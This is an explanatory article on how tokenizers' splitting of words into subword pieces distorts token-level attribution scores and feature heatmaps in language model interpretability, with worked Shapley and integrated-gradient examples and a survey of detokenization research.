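# How tokenization distorts token-level attributions in language model interpretability

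## Tokens, heatmaps and the assumption behind them

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens before the model processes it. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such models arrive at their outputs. Its tools commonly mark each token in a passage with a colour or number that shows how much the token contributed to an answer, or how active some internal component was at that token. Readers may naturally treat each marked token as a small piece of meaning with its own score. This is often harmless, but when it misleads, the cause is usually how the tokenizer divides the text.

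### How a tokenizer cuts words

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, originally a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems could handle words missing from a fixed word list. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a preset number of merges. It never pairs symbols from different words. The final vocabulary contains the initial characters plus one entry for each merge. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the learned merges. The GPT tokenizers run the same procedure on bytes and attach the space before a word to the word's first token.

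The demonstration code that Sennrich and colleagues published runs on four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The code first merges "e" and "s", which occur together nine times, because no pair is more frequent. The next merge produces "est", the English superlative suffix. The pair "w" and "e" occurs eight times. If "lower" had occurred four times, that pair would have been the most frequent, with ten occurrences, and the first new symbol would have been "we", which crosses the boundary between "low" and "er" and the one between "new" and "est". The procedure merges pairs based on their counts, without regard to meaning, so the counts determine whether a piece matches a morpheme, the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function.

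On real text, merging by frequency often produces tokens that don't match morphemes. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) found that the method frequently absorbs common affixes such as "-ly" and "pre-" into neighbouring pieces. OpenAI's documentation gives "encod" and "ing" as a typical split of "encoding", but Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, report that three generations of GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into enc | odings. The same tokenizers split the French "lapin" (rabbit) into lap | in, so it shares a token with the English "lap". Frequent words can stay whole even when they are long, as "telecommunications" does in GPT-4's tokenizer. This also hides morphemes, because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number. In the vocabulary that *Encoding and Propagation of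 Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examined, "grab" is 10013 and "grabs" is 42562, so the relation between the words can't be seen from their numbers.

Still, the pieces are not random. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) found that byte-pair splits match morpheme boundaries better than chance in all 15 languages it tested, and Haslett and Cai found that words sharing a token are on average closer in meaning than words paired at random. A token may well carry meaning, but it doesn't have to, and its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that it does.

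How often this matters depends on the text. Among the fairly common words that Haslett and Cai sampled, about a third of the English ones took more than one token, as did most words in each of the 40 other languages. In a larger list of English words from films and television, the share was two thirds. Words split less often in running text, because frequent words stay whole. On English Wikipedia, *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* counted 1.34 tokens per word of running text but 4.72 per distinct word. Vocabularies have also grown, from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 to 100,277 for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5 (the last two figures are from the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*). A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, though rare words, names and typing errors still split.

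The running example is "unhappiness", which *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) uses to illustrate the problem. A tokenizer might cut it as un | h | appiness. Its morphemes are un | happi | ness, which are a negating prefix, the root "happy" in its altered spelling, and a suffix that makes a noun. Only "un" appears in both lists. The token "h" has no meaning, and "appiness" combines most of the root with the whole suffix. The segmentation, or the particular way a string is cut, also depends on the tokenizer. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives unh | app | iness as a possible result from the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where even the prefix is no longer a separate token.

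Some tokens correspond to nothing the user wrote. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before all text. Chat systems also insert template tokens, which mark where a turn begins or ends and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The model processes these tokens like any others, and a display that covers the whole input will show scores for them too.

### What the model holds at each position

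These models are decoder transformers, which predict text one token at a time from left to right. The model looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

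Two kinds of component do the adding. Feed-forward networks work on each position separately. Attention brings in material from elsewhere: as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it, an attention head at one position has access to the vectors at that position and all preceding ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

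$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix that selects what to copy, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to one. The head computes the weights afresh for each text by comparing the vector at position $i$ with each of the others.

Because of the limit $j \le i$, the vectors at "un" cannot depend on later tokens, so they are the same whether the word turns out to be "unhappiness" or anything else that begins with that token. The word is still incomplete at "h", so the model cannot have the whole word in one vector until "appiness". That vector can also contain information from any earlier sentence. The label on a position is therefore a poor guide to what the vector there contains, because the label names only the input token and every layer adds information to the vector.

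### Input attribution

An input attribution scores every input token for its contribution to one output of the model, such as the probability of a particular next token. The definition in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also gives each score a sign if the method separates tokens that raised the output from those that lowered it. Most methods compare $F(x)$, the output on the real input $x$, with $F(x')$, the output on a baseline input $x'$ chosen to represent the absence of whatever is under study. Three methods are common in work on language models.

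Ablation replaces a single token with its baseline counterpart and takes the drop in the output as that token's score. It needs no access to the model's internals. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, which describes Meta's open-source attribution library, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn that ablation can miss interactions between tokens because it changes them one at a time. They also warn that the altered text may be unlike anything natural, in which case the model's output on it may not mean much.

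Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches in the real tokens one by one, crediting each with the resulting change in output. Because the credit depends on which tokens are already in place, the method averages over all possible orders. With $n$ tokens there are $n!$ orders, so in practice tools sample some of them.

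Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

There is no point halfway between two tokens, so for text the line runs through the space of token vectors, often starting from a vector of zeros. This gives one number for each entry of each token's vector, and the tool then combines these into one number per token.

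Both Shapley values and integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states for any attribution method:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The scores add up to exactly the change in output between the baseline and the real input, so each can pass for a share of that change. (For integrated gradients this survives the step to one number per token only if the tool sums the entries; taking the length of the vector instead, as some gradient methods do, breaks it.) Ablation has no such guarantee. A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues makes the difference visible. Let the output be the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. They compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, and the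 scores for ablation follow from its definition:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting either number to zero removes the whole output, so ablation gives each number full credit. The other two methods assign credit that adds up to the total, but they divide it differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective. The pieces of a split word are often like these two numbers, because the word is present only if all its pieces are.

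Attribution would have weaknesses even if every token were a perfect unit of meaning. Ferrando and colleagues note that popular methods give contradictory results, and that Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients have been proven to be potentially unreliable for predicting how a model would behave on changed inputs. They also note that researchers generally regard raw attention weights, which look like a ready-made attribution, as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour. Tokenization adds another problem, because tokens are not always meaningful units. Miglani and colleagues point out that a tokenizer can break "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and their library lets users score words, phrases or whole sentences instead. In their example, "Palm Coast", a city in Florida, gets a single score. But users have to choose these units themselves, and scoring individual tokens is still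 the simplest option.

### Features and activation heatmaps

The other common display comes from attempts to read the vectors themselves. Single entries of a vector tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it computes

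$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is now the model's vector at one position, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and, in the standard version, penalises the use of many directions at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is its activation, the strength with which the feature is present. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at any position; one of these SAEs has about 131,000 features in all. The hope is that each feature responds to one condition a person can recognise, such as text about unhappiness.

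An activation heatmap colours each token of a passage by how strongly one feature activates there. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows the passages in which a feature fires most strongly. SAEs for language models also treat tokens separately. Researchers train them on the activations of individual tokens, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes, and the equations above have no terms for neighbouring positions. An uncoloured token can mean that the feature responded weakly or not at all. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the SAEs of Gemma Scope 2, a recent set for Google's Gemma models, zero out every activation below a learned threshold, and other designs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

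An activation heatmap can look identical to an input attribution, but the two measure different things. An attribution is defined relative to an output and a baseline, and under completeness its scores sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. A heatmap involves neither, and the sum of its values has no particular meaning. It shows where a feature fires, but not which words made it fire or whether the firing affected what the model wrote. Suppose a feature for negative emotion fires on "appiness" but not on "un" or "h". This doesn't show that "un" played no part, since without it the word is "happiness" and the feature might not fire at all. To find out, one would have to run an attribution method with the feature's activation as $F$.

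A feature's effect on the output can be just as far from what its highlighted tokens suggest. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text on which it fires. Someone studying its heatmap would look for a common meaning in the highlighted tokens, when that meaning lies in the words that come next.

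### Three things the colours take for granted

Anyone who reads either display token by token assumes that a token is a unit of meaning, that the score at a position is about the text at that position, and that all positions are comparable.

Splitting words by frequency breaks the assumption that a token is a unit of meaning. No token in un | h | appiness stands for "happy", so no score can be the score of "happy". Under completeness, the scores of a word's pieces must also add up to the word's contribution, and the number of pieces is a by-product of letter statistics. A rare word split into four tokens can look unimportant next to a common one because its contribution is spread over four scores.

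A token's score doesn't reliably describe the text beneath it, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. The most relevant case is detokenization, in which a model's early layers combine the tokens of a word into one word representation. Kaplan and colleagues found this representation at the word's last token. A feature that responds to unhappiness should then fire on "appiness" because the model finishes assembling the word there, not because that string carries the emotion. This problem affects activation heatmaps more than attributions, which at least trace an effect back to the input.

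Scores at the first token and at template tokens are not comparable with scores at other tokens. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first position whatever token is there, a pattern known as an attention sink. The vectors at such positions can also contain a few enormous values, known as massive activations. Template tokens, too, attract attention and activation for reasons that have little to do with their content. Practitioners often discard the values at these positions. Paulo and colleagues, for example, excluded all activations on the BOS token when they interpreted features of a Gemma model, because they had heard that the SAEs were never trained on that position. If the first token is kept and the colour scale runs up to the highest value in the passage, an outlier there can make every word the user wrote look pale.

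## How splitting a word changes its attribution score

Most attribution methods treat each token as a separate contributor, so how a tokenizer splits a word can change the word's apparent importance even when the model's output does not change.

### A worked example

Suppose a text contains two words, A and B, and the output is 1 if both are intact and 0 otherwise. Both words are absent in the baseline. If each word is one unit, the words can be added in two orders. In each order, the second word raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each word comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

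If the tokenizer splits A into two tokens, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the output is 1 only when all three tokens are present, so in every order the credit goes to the last token added. Each token comes last in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. A's total therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and B's score drops to 1/3. A coloured display of the token scores may still make A look less important than before, because each of its tokens scores 1/3, while the unsplit word scored 1/2. More generally, if A has $m$ tokens and B has $n$, A's total is $m/(m+n)$, so a four-token name beside a one-token word would get 4/5.

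Ablation goes further wrong. Removing any of the three tokens brings the output to 0, so each scores 1 and A's total doubles.

| Units | Method | A's total | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $A_1$, $A_2$, $B$ | Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| $A$, $B$ | Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $A_1$, $A_2$, $B$ | Ablation | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Splitting a word can also lower its total. Suppose that either word is enough to produce the output. With words as units, the first to arrive gets the credit, which again gives 1/2 each. After the split, A's tokens earn credit only if both arrive before B. That happens in two of the six orders, so A's total falls to 1/3. (Ablation gives zero to everything here, split or not, because the output survives the loss of any one unit.)

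Both results follow from a general property of Shapley values. Any output that depends on which tokens are present can be written as a sum of terms, each of which belongs to one group of tokens and appears only when the whole group is present. Shapley values divide each term equally among the tokens in its group. When the output needs both words, the only term belongs to all three tokens, so A's two tokens receive 2/3 of it. When either word is enough, A and B each have a term worth 1, and a joint term of −1 corrects for double counting. Splitting A raises its share of the joint term from 1/2 to 2/3, so A's total score falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

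The same fact shows when segmentation has no effect on a word's Shapley total. If the words contribute additively, no term contains tokens from two different words, and the output has the form

$$f(S) = g_A(S_A) + g_B(S_B),$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens present and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the parts of it that belong to each word. A's tokens then share only A's own terms, and their scores add up to A's whole contribution however many tokens there are. But additivity is a poor assumption wherever one word changes the effect of another, as "not" does with "good".

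Ablation gives a split word the wrong total when its tokens interact, even if the effects of separate words simply add. If words A and B each add 1/2 to the output when intact, and A is split into $A_1$ and $A_2$, the Shapley values of the two halves are 1/4 each, which correctly sum to 1/2. Ablation gives each half 1/2 because losing either one destroys the word, so A's total is 1, twice what it should be. If the model could recognise A from either half alone, ablation would give both halves zero.

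### What completeness leaves open

The completeness of integrated gradients doesn't protect a word's share. For a continuous version of the example, let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the output be their product $ab$. Along the straight path from baseline to input, the sensitivity of the output to $a$ equals $\alpha$, the fraction of the path covered. If A consists of two tokens, the output is $a_1 a_2 b$ and the sensitivity to each token is $\alpha^2$. The scores are

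$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A's total again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Completeness permits this because it constrains only the sum of the scores over the whole input, which is 1 both times.

In a real model, even that sum can differ between segmentations. Let $x$ and $z$ be the token vectors of the same string segmented in two ways, with baselines $x'$ and $z'$. By completeness, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ and $F(z) - F(z')$, but these totals need not be equal. The model receives different vectors in the two cases, usually a different number of them, so its outputs may differ. The baselines can differ too, since a baseline of zero vectors has one for each token. When a word's score changes with its segmentation, the model's behaviour may have changed, or only the way credit is divided. Finding out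 which requires comparing the outputs, as re-segmentation tests do.

A token's score also depends on how the numbers for each entry of its vector are combined into one. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured how much this choice matters. They ran multilingual models on English sentences and their translations into four languages, matched the words, and checked whether matching words received similar scores. For integrated gradients, the average rank correlation was 0.19 when they averaged the entries and 0.61 when they took the length of the vector. Averaging ranks tokens exactly as summing does, so summing, which preserves completeness, was less consistent than taking the length. A method that always gave the longest words the highest scores might also be consistent across translations, so this test doesn't establish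 accuracy. But the result suggests that completeness is a weak reason to trust a set of scores.

### Sum, mean or maximum

Readers usually want one score per word, so many researchers compute token scores and then merge them. The merging rule can reverse the ranking of two words. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports token scores for the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Its method follows each token's contribution through the layers while holding the attention weights and feed-forward activations fixed. The scores add up to the model's raw score for the answer, before conversion to a probability. The surname has three tokens, Dar | rie | ux, with scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, while "mother" is a single token with a score of 2.09. Summing the surname's token scores gives 6.05, which ranks it above "mother", but averaging them gives 2.02, which ranks it below.

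| Merging rule | "Darrieux" | "mother" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.05 | 2.09 | "Darrieux" |
| Mean | 2.02 | 2.09 | "mother" |
| Maximum | 2.69 | 2.09 | "Darrieux" |
| First token only | 2.00 | 2.09 | "mother" |

No rule that computes word scores from token scores alone can be right in general. Suppose one word is split into tokens $A_1$ and $A_2$, another word is the single token $B$, and each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the output requires both words, the correct word-level values are 1/2 and 1/2. If each token simply adds 1/3 to the output, the correct values are 2/3 and 1/3. The token scores are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which word scores are correct.

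Research groups use different rules to combine token scores into word scores. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) studied classifiers that label news sentences as biased, and summed the Shapley values of each word's tokens to preserve their additive property. The word scores then have the same total as the token scores, but a word's share of that total still depends on its number of tokens.

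*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) gives each word the maximum of its token scores when comparing attribution methods with words that annotators had marked as important. A reason it gives is that this rule makes the evaluation invariant to differences in sub-tokenization. The rule does turn every method's output into word scores, but those scores still depend on the segmentation. In the additive example, splitting A cuts its maximum from 1/2 to 1/4 while B stays at 1/2.

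In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) average token scores to score sentences rather than words. Averaging stops a long sentence from scoring highly just because it has many tokens, but it also dilutes the contribution of one decisive word in a long sentence.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source attribution library with several built-in merging tools that users can chain together. The paper calls this aggregation "fundamental but often overlooked" and gives the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into Expl | anation. In a case study, the researchers examined how a Turkish-to-English translation model chooses between "he" and "she" for 49 occupations. They used yet another rule there, taking only the first token's score for occupations of several tokens, such as "bilim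 insanı" (scientist). Word scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state how they merged token scores.

### Grouping tokens before the computation

The alternative is to choose the units before computing the scores. Captum, the attribution library that Miglani and colleagues describe, lets users group several tokens with a mask, then perturbs the group as one unit and returns one score for it. In the worked example, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are then added and removed together, which leaves two units and two orders, so each word gets 1/2, as it did before the split. Ablation again gives A a score of 1. When either word is enough, the scores also return to their original values, because the calculation never includes only part of A. Grouping also reduces the computation, since twenty words of two tokens each have about a trillion subsets of tokens but only about a million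 subsets of words.

Hong and colleagues' paper allows a direct comparison, because Hong and colleagues also computed scores with each word's tokens as a single component from the start:

| Word | Token scores summed | Tokens grouped first |
|---|---|---|
| "Darrieux" | 6.05 | 4.12 |
| "Danielle" | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| "Catalonia" (from a second prompt) | 7.43 | 6.38 |

The scores for the whole Darrieux prompt sum to 22.26 by token and 22.23 by word, a difference small enough to be rounding error. Grouping tokens into words therefore raised the scores of some words and lowered those of others without changing the total.

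The difference comes from the method's feed-forward step, which divides each neuron's output among the components with a softmax. The softmax gives every component a positive share, even one with no connection to that neuron. A word split into three tokens gets three shares and a grouped word gets one, although that one share can be larger than the three combined if the pieces together match the neuron strongly. With the attention weights fixed, the attention and normalisation steps only scale and sum contributions, so grouping a word's tokens before or after these steps gives the same result.

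The paper still defends token scores, arguing that a high score on one piece of a word can reveal what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. "Catal", which receives 6.16 of the 7.43 points for "Catalonia", may be an example. This is a good reason to look at token scores alongside word scores, but not to treat them as word scores.

Grouping doesn't help with integrated gradients. Captum offers it for methods that perturb the input, while gradient methods typically return a score for every token. Even if one tied $A_1$ and $A_2$ to a single dial $t$, the output would become $t^2 b$, and the score of A would be

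$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which is exactly the sum of the two separate scores. Integrated gradients already moves all tokens from baseline to input together, so tying two of them changes nothing.

With perturbation methods, the user still has to choose the groups, and grouping words into a phrase affects scores in the same way as grouping tokens into a word. Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping a city with its state, or a name with its pronoun, because such pairs are highly correlated. Mihaila gives "not bad" as an expression whose meaning token scores may miss. The phrase would get one share of any joint effect as a single unit, but two shares as separate words. Grouping into morphemes is also difficult because a token may cross the boundary between two of them.

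### When the choice of rule matters in practice

In one set of experiments, the choice made little difference. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution can find the example in a prompt from which a model learns a rule. Most examples in each prompt fitted two rules. In one task, "aa" became "aaaa", which could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. Only one example showed which rule was correct, and a good attribution method should have ranked it at or near the top. The researchers tested six models on several such tasks and a simple recall task, and scored each example by summing the scores of its tokens.

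Using the maximum instead of the sum did not change the overall trends. Averaging the vectors of an example's tokens and then computing one attribution for the average also made very little difference, except for one method on one task.

This is only limited reassurance. The scores were for whole examples rather than words, and the examples in a prompt shared a template, so they often had similar numbers of tokens. When token counts are equal, the sum and the mean always give the same ranking. The test also depended only on which examples came first or second, not on the size of the scores.

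In another experiment in the same paper, Ye and colleagues removed both conditions. They had a Gemma model write out its reasoning before answering, then measured the share of total attribution that fell on that reasoning, which was long compared with any one example.

| Method | Share on the reasoning, sum | Share on the reasoning, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |
| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 19.2% |
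| Input × gradient | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Erasure | 82.1% | 82.1% |

The rule for merging token scores determines whether integrated gradients suggests that the model relied heavily on its written reasoning or hardly at all. But changing the rule only moved the rate at which the method ranked the decisive example first from 8.9% to 9.9%. Erasure gives identical figures under both rules because it removes each example as a unit, so there are no token scores to merge. The merging rule is therefore most likely to matter when units differ greatly in length and the reader cares about each unit's share of the attribution, as when a rare four-token name appears beside common one-token words.

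### Half-deleted words

Ablation and Shapley sampling run the model on altered text, and when they score single tokens, some of that text contains partial words. Removing "h" from un | h | appiness leaves "unappiness". Removing "un" leaves "happiness", but split as h | appiness. A tokenizer would probably encode "happiness" as a single token, so this split may have been rare in the model's training data. A deletion can also create a different word. Removing the first token of "spending", a word Miglani and colleagues mention, leaves "ending", so the score combines the effect of losing "spending" with the effect of adding "ending".

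Zaman and Belinkov point out that the output may drop after a deletion because the new input is strange, rather than because the deleted text was important. Replacing a token instead of deleting it doesn't solve this problem when the token is only part of a word. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural, such as one city for another, but "appiness" has no natural replacement after un | h. Ye and colleagues blocked attention to the erased tokens instead of removing them, which preserves the positions of the other tokens. But blocking only one token of a word would still leave the rest of the word as a fragment.

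Methods that mask many tokens at once almost always leave some words half-deleted. Suppose a text has ten words of two tokens each, and a tool keeps or drops each token independently with equal probability. Each word then has a 1/2 chance of losing exactly one token, so the chance that no word is half-deleted is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Nearly every output used in the explanation would therefore come from a text containing word fragments. Masking whole words avoids these fragments, although the remaining sentences may still be ungrammatical.

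### Finer units and the number of queries

Finer units also make an explanation harder to recover from a limited number of runs. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat masking as communication over a noisy line. The message is the set of units that matter, and each run of the model on a masked input, called a query, delivers a little information about it. If $k$ of $d$ units matter and every possible set is equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$ bits. If a query can deliver at most $C$ bits, then $T$ queries deliver at most $TC$. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when the message persistently needs more than this,

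$$\log_2 \binom{d}{k} > T\,C,$$

the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever procedure chooses the masks or analyses the results.

Splitting words into more tokens increases the left-hand side. Suppose two words matter in a text of 12. There are 66 possible pairs, so the message identifying the right pair takes about 6.0 bits. If every word is split into two tokens, the message must identify four tokens out of 24. There are 10,626 possible sets of four, so it takes about 13.4 bits. If each query provides as much information as before, the explanation needs more than twice as many queries.

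The paper's experimental results match the theory, but none of the experiments uses text. One is a simulation with 12 features. Another divides a photograph of an astronaut into regions and uses a simple formula in place of a trained model. With 300 queries, the recovered explanation was accurate when there were far fewer than 150 regions, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of regions approached 300.

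Karakaya and Ercetin then extend the idea to TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt by querying the model with some of them missing. They suggest by analogy that splitting text too finely may make faithful token-level explanations unattainable with a fixed number of queries, and they leave a rigorous test to future work.

The analogy is plausible but looser than the theorem, which concerns identifying exactly the right set of units. Estimated Shapley values can be useful even when they are only roughly right. Tokenization also differs from dividing a photograph into regions, because changing the tokenization changes the model's input, whereas an analyst can redraw the regions without affecting it.

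The capacity $C$ is also uncertain. Many language models give the same probabilities each time they process the same input, so much of the "noise" in the formula would be the model's departure from a simple sum of token effects. Karakaya and Ercetin treat that departure as random noise, which they note gives a lower bound on the capacity. A calculation based on a lower bound can show that recovery is possible, but not that it is impossible.

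Someone who needs only word scores can avoid most of the increase from splitting words by masking whole words instead of tokens. In languages that put spaces between words, it is easy to see which tokens belong together. Masking whole words in the 24-token text brings the figures back to 12 units and 6.0 bits, with the same tokenizer and model.

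## Where a split word is represented inside the model

An activation heatmap shows where in a text a feature fires, so reading one correctly requires knowing where the model represents the meaning of a split word. Most of the evidence points to the word's last token. The process that builds this representation is called detokenization. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into Libert | arian. More systematic tests followed in 2024 on models such as Llama-2-7B. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined the mechanism more closely and extended the work to newer models and other languages.

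### The last token comes to represent the word

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether Llama-2-7B's vectors distinguish real words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling those tokens while keeping each in its usual position, so "ing" still came at the end. At each layer, a classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword based on the four nearest vectors in a set of known words and nonwords.

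With the last token's vector, the classifier was near chance in the first few layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. With the second-to-last token's vector, for words of at least three tokens, it reached only 61%. If the classifier had only detected tokens that often occur together, the second-to-last token should have worked too, because it and the tokens before it also come from one word. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the opening tokens of a nonword can also begin a real word, but that fits the main conclusion that a position in the middle of a word holds little evidence about the unfinished word. The classifier's mistakes included labeling the rare word "Unitarianism" a nonword and the invented "nonwith" a word.

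The next experiment tested whether the last token's vector identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them at random, for example "cats" into ca | ts. At each layer, they compared the last token's vector with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary and counted a success if the closest match was the original word. They did the same with misspelled words, which the tokenizer splits because it has no entry for them.

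Words that always take several tokens have no input vector to compare with, so the researchers gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the vector of the word's last token in place of X, and checked whether the model wrote out the full word.

| Kind of word | Method | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word, split artificially | Closest input vector | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
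| Whole word with a typing error | Closest input vector | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Word that always takes several tokens | Repetition prompt | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to "unhappiness" and other words that tokenizers actually split. The model had never received such vectors as input, yet it could usually turn one back into several tokens in the right order. The experiment never recovered the other 22.6% of these words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of them, although the prompt may also have failed to extract one. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar patterns across their layers.

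Recovery also declined in the later layers, possibly because the vector at the last token had begun to represent the model's prediction of the next token. The last token is therefore a good place to look for the whole word only in a limited range of layers.

### How the model combines the tokens

The first step in representing a split word is attention between its tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended to the first much more strongly in layers 1 and 2 than single-token words attended to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, the difference reversed. The model seems to collect information from the first token early and then make little use of that token.

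Some of this preference is visible in a model's weights without running it on any text. Kamoda and colleagues broke down the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. One of the resulting terms depends on the content of the two tokens, apart from a scaling factor:

$$\frac{e_i\, W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors of the current and the earlier token, $W^{QK}$ combines the head's learned weights for comparing tokens, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are normalising factors. For the current token "iens", the earlier token with the highest value in two of the heads is "sap", which completes "sapiens". For "tarian" it is "Liber". Separate terms favour nearby positions whatever tokens are there, so a head can prefer a token that is both close and a likely partner. One head also pairs "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael",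 which suggests that the same mechanism joins names as well as the pieces of words.

Feed-forward networks produce the representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the feed-forward output at the last token usually resembled the whole word before the full vector at that position did. They then split words such as "eating" into eat | ing and removed only the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect. In a second test, they split the names of countries in two and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones. The model therefore appears to use the assembled word in later steps, such as recalling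 a fact about it.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two parts with activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. They again split words that the tokenizer keeps whole, then measured how similar the last token's vector near the end of the network was to the intact word's vector. In Llama-2-7B, the similarity was 0.91 between po | or and "poor", but only 0.48 between err | or and "error". Both splits end in the same token, so any difference between their vectors at that position must have come from the first token through attention.

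For pairs like this, copying a single attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between the failed word's vector and the successful word. In pairs that share the first token instead, such as fo | lder and fo | od, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention thus supplies a signal that depends on the first token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the token already at the last position. The attention signal is weak, with an average similarity to the intact word's input vector of only 0.053 in the three most important heads, so attention does not supply a representation of the whole word.

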